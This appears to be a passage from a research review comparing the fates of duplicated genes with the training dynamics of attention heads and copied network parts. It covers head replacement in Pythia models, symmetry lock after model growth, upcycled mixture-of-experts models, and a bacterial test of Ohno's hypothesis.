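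This is evidence that heads with the same job can persist together, at least for a while. It is less clear whether dosage selection keeps them. In Singh and colleagues' model, a larger combined output probably still lowers the training loss a little after accuracy has reached its ceiling, but the benefit must be small. Their task also gave the second layer only one job, so its heads had no other useful job to diverge into.

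### One head replaces another

Language models perform many tasks, and the heads that perform a particular task often change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits behind four tasks. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance and scored its heads for known behaviours.

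In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 2,000) and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). The model still completed sentences like the one about Mary and John correctly, because other heads moved the names instead. Something similar happened to successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, 5.9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0 gained it.

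Head 4.6 suddenly stopped acting as a name mover. This suggests that the gradient changed the head, because weight decay alone acts much more slowly.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads. In the finished model, the steps are much the same as in GPT-2 small and end with the name movers, but the copy-suppression heads help instead of hindering, because they lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, they measured how much of the possible effect passed through the expected kind of head. These shares remained fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and the share for the last step was above 70%. The model therefore kept the same algorithm while the heads that carried it out changed.

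Biologists know this pattern as developmental system drift. Two related species can inherit the same trait from a common ancestor but build it with different genes or signals. For example, the roundworms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* form a vulva from corresponding cells but use different signalling pathways to start the process. Selection preserves the trait, but the genes and signals that produce it can change as long as the trait survives each step. Training is similar because the loss depends on whether the model gets the name right, not on which head supplies it.

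### A replacement in detail

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such a replacement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied subject–verb agreement in sentences like "The key to the cabinet is", where the verb has to match "key" rather than the closer noun, "cabinet". Some head has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

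Let $G$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one, averaged over sentences. To test a head, Yao and colleagues replaced its output either with its average or with its output on a partner sentence whose subject has the other number. They calculated

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{average}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G-G_{\text{partner}}},$$

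where $G_{\text{partner}}$ is the preference for the same verb when the model reads the whole partner sentence. A head scores 100% on necessity if averaging its output removes the preference entirely, and 100% on sufficiency if swapping its output has the same effect as swapping the subject.

Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8 heads, learned agreement by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training. At that point, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it stayed so through the end of training, with 15.2 as a weaker second channel. In the finished model, $G$ is 3.48, so the right verb is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Averaging the output of head 13.7 reduces $G$ to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Its sufficiency is 68%.

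Although $G$ rose over the same period, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. The behaviour was largely but not perfectly preserved.

The change from head 15.7 to head 13.7 was gradual. Yao and colleagues traced which of the two heads the most important neurons worked with. Early on these neurons mostly worked with 15.7, then many worked with both, and by the end most worked with 13.7. The two heads therefore shared a function for some time, as duplicate genes do, before 13.7 took over. The contribution of 15.7 to agreement fell to almost nothing, but this doesn't mean that the head decayed, because it may have gone on to perform other functions.

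Yao and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seeds. The set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in all ten of these models and in Pythia-1b.

Turnover also occurs in other tasks and models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that induction begins early in three models with about a billion weights, but that the set of heads responsible for it changes substantially afterwards. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests how well models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In a model with 14 million weights, ablating head 3.1 reduced performance earlier in training, and ablating head 3.2, in the same layer, reduced it later. Head 3.2 may have replaced head 3.1, although the effects also varied with the layer at which the researchers measured performance.

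Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models after removing or repeating influential training samples and observed that some induction heads in the 160-million-weight model seemingly "handed off" their role. One head's induction score was 0.26 lower, while other heads had higher scores. In the 14-million-weight model, no score changed by much more than 0.1, and most heads changed in the same direction. These are differences between runs with altered and unaltered data, so they show that another head can end up with the role, but not that one head had it first and another took it over within a single run. Chen and colleagues present the observation as an open question.

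### Whether circuits shrink

If training eliminated redundant parts as genomes do, the circuit for a task should shrink after the model learns the task. Yao and colleagues found some evidence of this for neurons. At each checkpoint, they ranked neurons at the subject's position by their contribution to agreement and counted how many they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The number generally fell during the first half of training and then levelled off.

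The decline was uneven. In Pythia-1b, the count was 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the ten runs of Pythia-410m, the count rose sharply late in training, alongside spikes in the training loss. A neuron that leaves this set may not have decayed, since it may still serve other tasks.

Yao and colleagues reduced the final circuit of Pythia-1b by hand to 18 neurons and head 13.7, with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. This shows that the final circuit is compact, but it is not further evidence that the circuit shrank during training, because they did not prune an early circuit in the same way. They propose that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for the later one, but leave this to future work.

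Attention heads can show the opposite trend. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten runs of Pythia-160m at 56 checkpoints in total. They used pairs of sentences about two people, where the right answer is a different name in each sentence. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last word of one sentence with those from its partner. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the partner's answer in more than 90% of 1,000 pairs.

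In the most closely followed run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Yet the share of sentences for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times.

Some of these changes may be small effects that cross the threshold. If a head's success rate drops from 91% to 89%, the count rises from one head to two even though little has changed. The fall from 93% to 29% is far too large to explain this way.

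Chance strongly affects how many heads are needed. At the end of training, one head was sufficient in two of He and colleagues' ten runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, they found no sufficient set smaller than five. All ten models were at least 91% accurate. They had the same architecture and the same amount of training, so the differences must come from their random starting weights and the order of the data. In the theory of Catteau and colleagues, the amount of data determines whether heads specialize, but in these runs it did not determine how many heads were needed.

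The results of Yao and colleagues do not directly contradict those of He and colleagues, since the two studies cover different tasks and count different things. Together they show that training does not always concentrate each task in fewer parts. Tigges and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about their four tasks, finding that the size of a circuit could remain stable or fluctuate considerably, with no clear pattern.

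### Heads that grow apart

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied how heads diverge in a small language model with two layers of heads and no neurons. They tracked each head's complexity through training, measured by how precisely the loss depends on the head's weights.

Keep the rest of the model fixed, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of one head's weights for which the loss changes by less than $t$. The refined local learning coefficient of the head is

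$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} .$$

For example, suppose a head has 1,000 weights, and the loss rises with the square of any change in 40 of them but does not depend on the others. Then $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{40/2}$, so halving $t$ divides the volume by $2^{20}$, and the coefficient $\lambda$ is 20. An idle head whose weights do not affect the loss has a coefficient of zero. Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient from random changes to the weights, and they trust the resulting ranking of heads more than the exact values.

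The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, such as induction or attending to the previous token. This is good evidence that heads differentiate, but not that they once did the same work, since two heads can be equally complex when each has memorized different phrases.

The case most like subfunctionalization is a pair of induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7. At the end of training, their coefficients were nearly identical on ordinary training text, but head 1.6 had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head and looked for the tokens whose prediction worsened most. For head 1.6, these tended to be in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, whereas head 1.7 mattered more for less code-like text.

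Multigram heads, which predict common short sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, also changed roles. At first, those in both layers seem to have memorized simple sequences independently. Later, those in the first layer forgot some of these sequences and began to supply information to the second layer, whose heads specialized in more complicated patterns. For instance, ablating head 0.7 affected one set of sequences at step 8,500, but by the end of training it mainly affected bracket matching, which is also the specialty of head 1.5. Head 1.5 depended on the first layer for nested brackets but hardly at all for simple ones.

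This partly resembles neofunctionalization, because head 0.7 took up work it hadn't done before. But in neofunctionalization, a duplicate gene can change its function because its partner keeps performing the old one. Wang and colleagues report that some sequences moved from the first layer to the second, which implies that the second-layer heads acquired at least part of the old work instead of merely keeping it. The first-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' model changed in a similar way, lowering the loss directly for a time but by the end only through the induction heads they supplied.

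*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) describes specialization on a larger scale, in a model with about 1,000 heads that has to recall facts about people and places. Heads first converge on general roles, and more specialized roles appear later, much as in the solvable models of Sagitova and colleagues. Specialized heads often return to more general roles, but new specialized heads appear faster than existing ones revert.

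### Heads that go quiet

Clear cases of decay are harder to find. The best candidates are heads that come to direct most of their attention to the first token, which can be a way of adding almost nothing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the number of these heads rose during training from 7 to 63 in Pythia-1b, about half of its heads, and from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B. No head left this group after joining it, whereas heads both joined and left the group of induction heads.

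A change that is never reversed resembles gene loss. But an attention pattern isn't enough to show that a head is idle, let alone idle on all kinds of text. It is also unclear how many of these heads did something useful before the change, and any that didn't have not decayed.

*Time Course MechInterp* finds that the number of heads active on its tasks grew from 113 to 423 during training, or from 11% to 41% of the total. Inactive heads often became specialized, and specialized heads often became inactive again. On these tasks, then, inactive heads were unlike disabled genes, which rarely recover, though the heads may have been active on other text.

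### Which fates the checkpoints support

The table lists the strongest evidence for each outcome and what it lacks.

| Outcome | Strongest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Singh and colleagues: several heads share one job after the model has mastered it | Other jobs that the heads could have taken on |
| Divergence by subfunctionalization | Wang and colleagues: one of two induction heads favours code | Proof that the heads once did the same work and that each is now needed for its part |
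| Divergence by neofunctionalization | Wang and colleagues: first-layer heads take on a supporting role | A partner that kept the old work throughout |
| Decay | *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*: heads that settle on the first token never leave it | Proof that the heads had a job before and do nothing now |
| Replacement | Yao and colleagues: head 13.7 takes over agreement from 15.7 and 15.2 | A test of whether the old heads can still do the job |

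Replacement has the best support, since researchers have seen it in several tasks and models. It is not a standard fate of duplicate genes, because the heads need not have started with a common function, and the later head often acquires the function while the earlier one is already performing it. The last stage does resemble gene loss, since one of two heads that can perform the function stops doing so. However, a replaced head might look like a weak duplicate, or like a head that never had the function, if researchers examine only the end of training.

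None of the results meets Birchler's criteria for subfunctionalization. The two induction heads come closest, but both perform induction generally, and the kinds of text they specialize in overlap. Nobody has shown that either head handled both kinds of text before the other specialized. Wang and colleagues found that the two heads developed their in-context abilities at different times, which makes a clean split of one shared function less likely.

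The spread from one head to five in Pythia-160m looks more promising at first, because one head initially produced nearly all of the effect and several were later needed to reach the same threshold. This could be subfunctionalization if each head now handles different sentences, but it is closer to hypofunctionalization if all five contribute a little to every sentence. The success rates can't distinguish these cases, but amplifying the strongest head could. Even a real division would have to last, and the set changed size twelve times, so it seems able to return to a single head.

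### A primary head and its backup

No published study appears to have followed a primary head and its backup through training. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may keep performance stable when heads change roles, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

GPT-2 small is a poor subject for such a study because OpenAI released only its final weights. Gong and colleagues report that its backup head 10.6 puts 29% of its attention on the right name, but nobody can check whether that share was higher earlier in training. Researchers at Stanford later trained five models with the same architecture and saved checkpoints during training. A study by He and colleagues examined one of these models at eight points in training. It tested which sets of heads were sufficient, but not how the remaining heads responded when a primary head was removed.

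The agreement heads in Pythia-1b would be a good place to start. The old primaries, heads 15.7 and 15.2, are in a later layer than the new primary, head 13.7, so both can respond to its absence. They might have become its backups, as Rushing and Nanda suggest for later name movers. Yao and colleagues tested heads one at a time while the others were working, which can miss a suppressed backup.

Ablating head 13.7 at successive checkpoints and measuring how much number information 15.7 then carries would reveal whether 15.7 is a backup. If 15.7 regains its early importance each time, it has kept its old ability. If its response weakens from one checkpoint to the next, the ability is decaying, and the checkpoints would show how fast. The same measurements before step 18,000 would show whether 13.7 was itself a backup before it took over.

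## Experiments that begin with exact copies

The heads of an ordinary model never start out identical, so even a complete set of checkpoints can't show what training does to exact copies. Biologists have studied exact copies by duplicating a gene in bacteria and tracking both, and engineers often enlarge a trained network by copying some of its parts.

### One gene or two in bacteria

In earlier laboratory experiments with duplicate genes, the number of copies could change, so any benefit might have come from the extra product alone. In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, Ljiljana Mihajlovic and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed at one or two. They used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a gene for a fluorescent protein that glows about equally brightly in blue and green.

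The researchers put two copies of the gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The copies faced in opposite directions, which makes it harder for a cell to gain or lose one by accident. Each copy had its own chemical switch, so the researchers could test the two separately. The single-copy populations carried the same plasmid, except that three changes to one copy's protein stopped it from glowing.

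In each round of evolution, Mihajlovic and colleagues mutated the genes, changing about two amino acids per gene, then returned them to bacteria and used a cell sorter to keep the cells with the desired glow. The sorter kept the best 60% of cells in the first round, 1% in the second and 0.01% in each of the last three. The experiment used six selection rules: green, blue, both colours, green without blue, blue without green, and no selection. Each rule had three replicates for each number of copies, for a total of 36 runs of five rounds. The most detailed results are for green.

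A second copy acted as a backup in the first two rounds, but not after that. In the first round, mutation destroyed the glow in 73.7% of single-copy variants but only 59% of double-copy ones. That is close to the $0.74^2$, or 55%, expected if the two copies fail independently. In the second round, 36% of double-copy variants still glowed after mutation, compared with 18.4% of single-copy ones.

The likely reason is that most cells no longer had two working copies. Mihajlovic and colleagues sampled about 300 double-copy variants per round and switched on one copy at a time. One copy was inactive in 38% of cells after one round and in 81% after four.

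Before that happened, the spare copy had some of the effects Ohno predicted. After the first round, genes in double-copy populations carried an average of 0.83 protein-changing mutations, compared with 0.46 in single-copy populations, and selection against harmful mutations was weaker in the double-copy populations. One useful pair of mutations combined a change that shifts the glow towards green with another that helps the protein fold. This pair passed 1% frequency in all three double-copy populations in round three, one round earlier than in the single-copy populations.

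But green fluorescence evolved no faster in the double-copy populations than in the single-copy ones. The double-copy populations were brighter in every round, but their ancestor was already about 1.5 times as bright as the single-copy ancestor. Relative to their own ancestor, the single-copy populations were brighter in rounds one, two and five, and there was no significant difference in the other two. The second copy therefore gave no advantage beyond dosage.

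Mihajlovic and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the spare copy was lost quickly, and the other is that this protein needs only one mutation to become much greener. Because there were more than 10,000 cells and the mutation rate was high, the two main greening mutations appeared in the first round whether or not the cells had a spare gene. A function that requires several mutations might benefit more from a duplicate.

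The runs that selected for both colours tested escape from adaptive conflict. Mutations that improve green reduce blue, so the researchers expected each copy to specialize in one colour. They found no specialization in cells with two working copies, and the main mutations that improve green stayed below 1% in these populations. So two copies and a trade-off are not always enough to make the copies specialize, at least within five rounds.

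It is hard to say how far these results apply to genes in nature. A single round disabled about three quarters of all gene copies, whereas the estimated rate for natural genes is closer to one in a million per generation. At the experiment's rate, a useful mutation often lands in a copy that another mutation has just broken. The experiment also tested only one protein. It kept single-copy and double-copy cells apart, so the double-copy cells' extra brightness could not help them outcompete the single-copy cells.

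### Copies that drift apart

Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, describe HyperCloning, a method for turning a small trained language model into a larger one that at first makes exactly the same predictions. To double the model's width, they stack two copies of every vector and build each large weight matrix from four half-strength copies of the small one:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W/2 & W/2\\ W/2 & W/2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\x\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}Wx\\Wx\end{bmatrix}.$$

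HyperCloning adds attention heads to a model by duplicating existing ones. In tests on three models, it raised the number of heads per layer from 16 to 32, so each head began with an exact twin. The enlarged models had between 1.3 and 2.9 billion weights. With further training, they reached the final accuracy of models of the same size that started from random weights 2.2 to 4 times faster.

Samragh and colleagues checked whether the copies stayed alike by measuring the cosine similarity between the two halves of each row in the enlarged matrices. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity started at 1 and fell in most of the layers they examined.

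A second measurement supports this. Copied blocks add no new directions to a matrix, so half of the singular values in the enlarged matrices were zero at the start. After training, the largest model's matrices used about as many directions as those of a model with a random start. However, the similarity measurements covered the feed-forward layers (the blocks of neurons) and the final layer that scores tokens, not the twin heads.

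Since exact copies receive equal gradients, something must have affected them differently. Samragh and colleagues think it was probably randomness such as dropout, but they don't give a dropout rate or report a run without it.

### Copies that seem to stay locked

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *SPARKLING*. Their main model was a mixture-of-experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, doubled its width by copying, and then trained it on another 100 billion.

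They copied channels, which are single entries in the model's vectors together with the weights attached to them. They doubled the channels inside each expert in some runs, the width of the residual stream in others, and both in others. The number of attention heads stayed the same.

Plain copying left the predictions intact but led to a higher final loss than filling the new channels with random numbers or zeros on one side. Yu and colleagues attribute this to symmetry lock. They show that the argument holds for both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the directions of an update more independent. Muon also updates two equal blocks equally, so it can't separate them.

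They then varied how they handled the optimizer's running averages when copying. Resetting all of the averages and duplicating them along with the weights both gave poor results, and both treat original and copy alike. Resetting only the copies' averages led to a faster recovery and a lower final loss. Temporarily raising the copies' learning rate to 1.3 times its current value lowered the loss further.

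The table gives the final training losses for runs that doubled the channels inside each expert.

| Model | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Small model, never enlarged | 2.3673 |
| Plain copying | 2.3276 |
| Copying, with noise added to one copy and subtracted from the other | 2.3256 |
| Copying, with the output divided 1:2 between the copies | 2.3180 |
| Copying, with unequal optimizer averages and learning rates | 2.3153 |
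| Large model trained from scratch | 2.3096 |

The second row is hard to reconcile with a complete lock. If every copy stays identical to its original, the enlarged network can compute only what the small one could, so its loss should end up near 2.3673. But plain copying closed 69% of the gap between the small model and the large one trained from scratch. Step size could explain part of this, because two locked copies of a weight change their sum twice as fast as a single weight changes. A more natural explanation is that many copies separated, but later or less fully than in the best runs, which closed 90% of the gap.

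Yu and colleagues did not measure how similar the copies were. They use the mathematics and the losses to infer that the copies stay locked together, but losses can improve for other reasons. Raising the learning rate for all weights, old and new, brought the loss to 2.3193, so some of the gain may come from a higher learning rate rather than from breaking the symmetry. In an ordinary model with one feed-forward block per layer, the full method ended at a loss of 2.4801, almost the same as the 2.4809 from naive expansion.

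### What would settle the disagreement

Both studies found that adding noise to one copy and subtracting it from the other hardly helped, but they drew different conclusions from this result. Samragh and colleagues preferred the version without noise, which has one fewer setting to tune. Yu and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise is too weak a remedy.

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from noise. Enlarged models learned faster with copying plus noise than with copying alone, and faster still when the inherited weights were also shrunk. The researchers consider noise critical for breaking symmetry, but it also helped when they filled the new space with zeros instead of copies. The strength of the noise affected the speed of learning more than the final loss.

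Several conditions differ between HyperCloning and SPARKLING, and any of them could matter:

- **Noise at the start.** The main text of *Scaling Smart* reports a noise-free method, but the recipe in its appendix includes random numbers. If the measured models contained them, their copies were never exact.
- **Dropout.** Samragh and colleagues suspect it, while the SPARKLING recipe doesn't mention it.
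- **Learning rate.** The peak rate was 0.00015 to 0.0003 for HyperCloning and about 0.002 for SPARKLING. In theory, noise from random batches holds near-copies together more strongly at higher rates.
- **What the researchers measured.** One study compared weights and the other compared losses.

A decisive test would use a single model and measure the similarity of its copies directly. The first run would have no noise, no dropout and arithmetic that gives the same result every time, because tiny rounding differences could also separate the copies. In that run, the similarity should stay at exactly 1. Adding one source of asymmetry at a time would then show which sources separate the copies and whether lower loss goes with lower similarity.

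### Copied experts

Engineers can also turn an ordinary language model into a mixture-of-experts by using copies of each trained feed-forward block as the experts, a method called upcycling. The router begins with random weights and sends different tokens to different copies, so the copies receive different gradients from the start. Symmetry lock should not be a problem, but the copies may still fail to specialize.

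*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to initialize eight experts. After plain copying, the router sent nearly all tokens to two experts in each layer and used most of the others little or not at all. The effect resembles gene loss, although the unused experts were undamaged. This may happen because spreading tokens among identical experts brings no benefit, while any expert the router happens to select gets more training and becomes a better choice.

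A rule that balanced the load within each layer reduced this problem but did not noticeably improve the model. The copies can therefore all be used without doing different work.

Replacing half of the channels in each copy with random ones worked better. Nakamura and colleagues chose these channels separately for each expert. The experts then specialized in Japanese, English or computer code, much like those in a model trained from scratch. The table gives average scores on 12 tests after 500 billion tokens of further training. The 1.5 billion in the table is the number of weights in the model before upcycling.

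| Starting point of the experts | Score, 152 million weights | Score, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in the rest of the model | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half of the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half of the channels random | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| Entirely random, with the rest of the model copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The last row is the most surprising because plain copies of trained experts did worse in the long run than random experts in an otherwise copied model. Inherited ability helps a copy early on, but it also seems to keep the copies too similar.

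If that is right, copies of a better-trained original should be harder to separate. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained models on various amounts of text before and after upcycling. Their losses fit the formula

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E ,$$

where $D_1$ is the number of tokens before copying, $D_2$ the number after it, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger $D_1$ lowers the loss at first but weakens the exponent of $D_2$, so the model then improves more slowly.

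The size of this effect is uncertain. Each tenfold increase in $D_1$ reduced the exponent by about 0.02 in fits for a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only about 0.002 in the fit across all model sizes.

Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a long-trained block are already close to a good solution and therefore diversify less easily. They call this an intuitive explanation and did not measure how different the experts became. A similar slowdown, called ossification, occurs when a long-trained model learns a new task without any copying, so a lack of diversity may not be the cause. In preliminary runs, Liew and colleagues saw no benefit from adding noise to the copies or partly changing their weights. Nakamura and colleagues found that re-randomizing half of each copy gave an advantage that grew over long training, so training length may explain why the two results differ.

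Making experts different from one another does not guarantee that they will improve the original model. *SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) upcycled a small speech model and trained it on about 6,900 hours of speech translation. On its diversity measure, plain copies scored 0.01%, copies with added noise 2%, and partly re-randomized copies 99.99%. Translation quality rose in the same order, with BLEU scores of 17.19, 18.36 and 18.85. But the original model, given the same training and no extra experts, scored 19.66.

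Their own method scored 22.24. In each enlarged layer, one copy of the original block handles every token, and the other experts start as small additions built from different components of the original weights. The enlarged model therefore begins close to the old one. All the upcycled models in this comparison had an intact copy of the original block, so the copy alone can't explain the improvement. The best score also depended on training the new experts in two stages, which the other methods did not do. But a version trained in one stage still beat all the alternatives, so Shan and colleagues attribute most of the gain to how the other experts started. When there is little data for further training, it seems to matter that the new parts differ from one another without disturbing the old function.

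### Ohno's arrangement by hand

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, recreated something like Ohno's scenario in a transformer with 12 layers and 253 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. Lok added three copies of each layer after the originals, 36 in all. A number called a gate multiplied each copy's output. All the gates started at zero, so the copies were initially silent and did not change the model's predictions.

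Lok then froze the original layers and trained only the copies and their gates, first on books and then, in some runs, on code. To test whether the copies contributed separately, Lok calculated how a small change in each gate would alter the model's output. Both before and after training, all 36 effects were independent of one another and of a sample of effects from the original weights.

This count is weak evidence of divergence because it was already 36 at the start, when exact copies should have given at most 12. While all the gates are at zero, every added layer receives the same input, so three exact copies of one layer should have identical effects. The layers were probably not quite identical when Lok measured them. Lok's usual recipe adds noise to the copies, although most of the runs were supposed to omit it.

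A measure that also accounts for the relative strength of the effects is more informative. Out of a possible 36, it was about 29 for copied layers before training and 36 for layers with random weights. After training, the copies scored about 31, so they had become only slightly less redundant.

The copies did take on new work. The effects of their gates after training on books shared only about 5 of 36 directions with the effects after training on code. But each new subject displaced the previous one. After training on code, the model's perplexity on books rose from 28 to 481.

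The model got worse even at its original function. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 25.9 to about 92, although none of the original weights had changed. The copies come after the original layers and alter the residual stream before it reaches the output. An unchanged gene usually keeps making a working protein whatever happens to its duplicate, but later layers can disrupt the function of an unchanged layer. A cloned head that learns a new function could likewise disrupt the original one, because both heads write to the same stream.

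### How the genes and the networks compare

| Question | Duplicate genes in *E. coli* | Copied network parts |
|---|---|---|
| Do exact copies separate without help? | Yes, because mutation hits each copy separately | Not in theory; in practice the evidence conflicts |
| What happens to a spare copy? | Damage soon disables it in most cells | It may go unused, but no study reports that it decayed |
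| Do two copies divide the old work? | Not when selection favours both colours | Experts specialize by kind of text, mainly after partial re-randomization |
| Does a copy help with new work? | Only through extra product | Enlarged models usually learn faster than random ones, at least at first |
| Does the old function survive? | Yes, under constant selection for it | Not when further training ignores it |

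The main difference between duplicate genes and copied network parts is what limits their divergence. The duplicate genes differed almost immediately, but most of the differences were damage, and one copy was usually lost before it could do anything new. Network parts such as channels don't suffer this damage, but exact copies of them may not change independently at all.

Extra product can keep a duplicate gene in the genome until a useful mutation arrives. For network copies, the effective remedies make the two unequal by giving them different optimizer averages, learning rates, output strengths or starting weights. Randomizing half of a gene would usually destroy its function, but training can rebuild the re-randomized half of an expert because it improves all the weights at once.

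The comparisons in the fourth row are not equivalent. The bacterial experiment separated the effect of a second copy from the effect of more protein. The network experiments mostly compare an enlarged model with a randomly initialized one of the same size, so they measure the benefit of inherited weights rather than of having two copies. The small model in the SPARKLING experiments is a better control, but enlarging it also adds capacity.

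### How well other parts stand in for heads

Channels are a good substitute for heads in studying symmetry lock, but a poor one in studying what happens after the lock breaks. Two channels in the same layer receive the same input and add their outputs together, as two heads do, and the equal-gradient argument covers both. But a channel inside one of Yu and colleagues' experts has about 3,000 weights, compared with about 197,000 for a head in GPT-2 small, and it can't move information between positions. It therefore has fewer ways to differ from its copy, and the two have less work to divide. Random noise can trap near-copies more easily when they have few ways to differ, so heads may also escape a lock more easily than channels.

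Experts are large enough to perform several functions, but the router sends them different tokens. Attention heads have no router, and each one receives the whole text, so two heads can divide the work only by learning to respond to different parts of it. Copied heads may therefore specialize less readily than copied experts.

Lok measured only whole copied layers, which contain neurons as well as heads. A copied layer that comes after the original could become a backup in the strict sense because it can respond to the original's output, which a copied head in the same layer as the original cannot do.

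The closest evidence may already exist in the enlarged models of Samragh and colleagues, in which every head started with an exact copy. Comparing the attention matrices $M_h=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and the output matrices $B_h=W_OW_V$ of each pair would show whether the copies diverged, but not what happened to their functions, because the researchers doubled the rest of the model at the same time.

### Cloning a single head

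In a cleaner experiment, researchers could take a Pythia checkpoint, add a copy of just one head to the same layer, and continue training. If they halve the output weights of both heads, the layer's output stays the same at first, because $\tfrac12 B_h+\tfrac12 B_h=B_h$. Leaving both at full strength would be closer to a gene duplication, which at first often doubles the amount of product. Comparing the two versions would show whether training restores the original total, and whether it does so by weakening both heads or just one.

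The choice of head also matters, because theory predicts that copies divide their work more readily if the original had several jobs, especially jobs that require attention to different places at once. A head that helps with both code and prose would be a good candidate, as would a head that seems to have only one job, for comparison. The runs could differ in the following ways.

| Run | What it would test |
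|---|---|
| Exact copy, equal optimizer averages, no dropout | Whether the lock holds in practice |
| Copy with a little noise, at several strengths | Whether small differences grow or shrink |
| Exact copy, with optimizer averages reset for one head | Whether the SPARKLING remedy works for heads |
| Exact copy, with whole heads dropped at random | Whether dropout keeps both heads on the same job |
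| New head with random weights | Whether a shared origin affects the outcome |
| No new head | What would have happened to the original anyway |

Repeating the runs with stronger, weaker and no weight decay would test whether weight decay removes spare heads. Each run would have to last tens of thousands of steps, because weight decay shrinks even an unused head slowly. The outcome for any single pair could also depend on chance, so the experiment would need many heads and several random seeds.

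At each checkpoint, researchers would compare the two heads' matrices and their outputs on many kinds of text. They would ablate each head alone and both together. To rule out hypofunctionalization, they would also ablate one head and double the other's output.

Unlike biologists studying old duplicates, researchers running this experiment still have the ancestor. They could replace the pair with the original head and see which functions return and which are missing. If the rest of the model has changed, the old head may no longer work with it, so a second set of runs could freeze everything except the two heads. Any function that the pair performs and the ancestor cannot would then be good evidence of neofunctionalization.

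The theory predicts that with weight decay and a single job, one head should gradually take over while the other fades. With conflicting jobs, the heads should divide them once something has made the two copies differ. With random dropping of heads, both should keep the same job at similar strength. If the random new head ends up in the same position as the copy, a shared origin matters less for heads than for genes. That would contradict what Calabretta and colleagues found in their evolved robot controllers.
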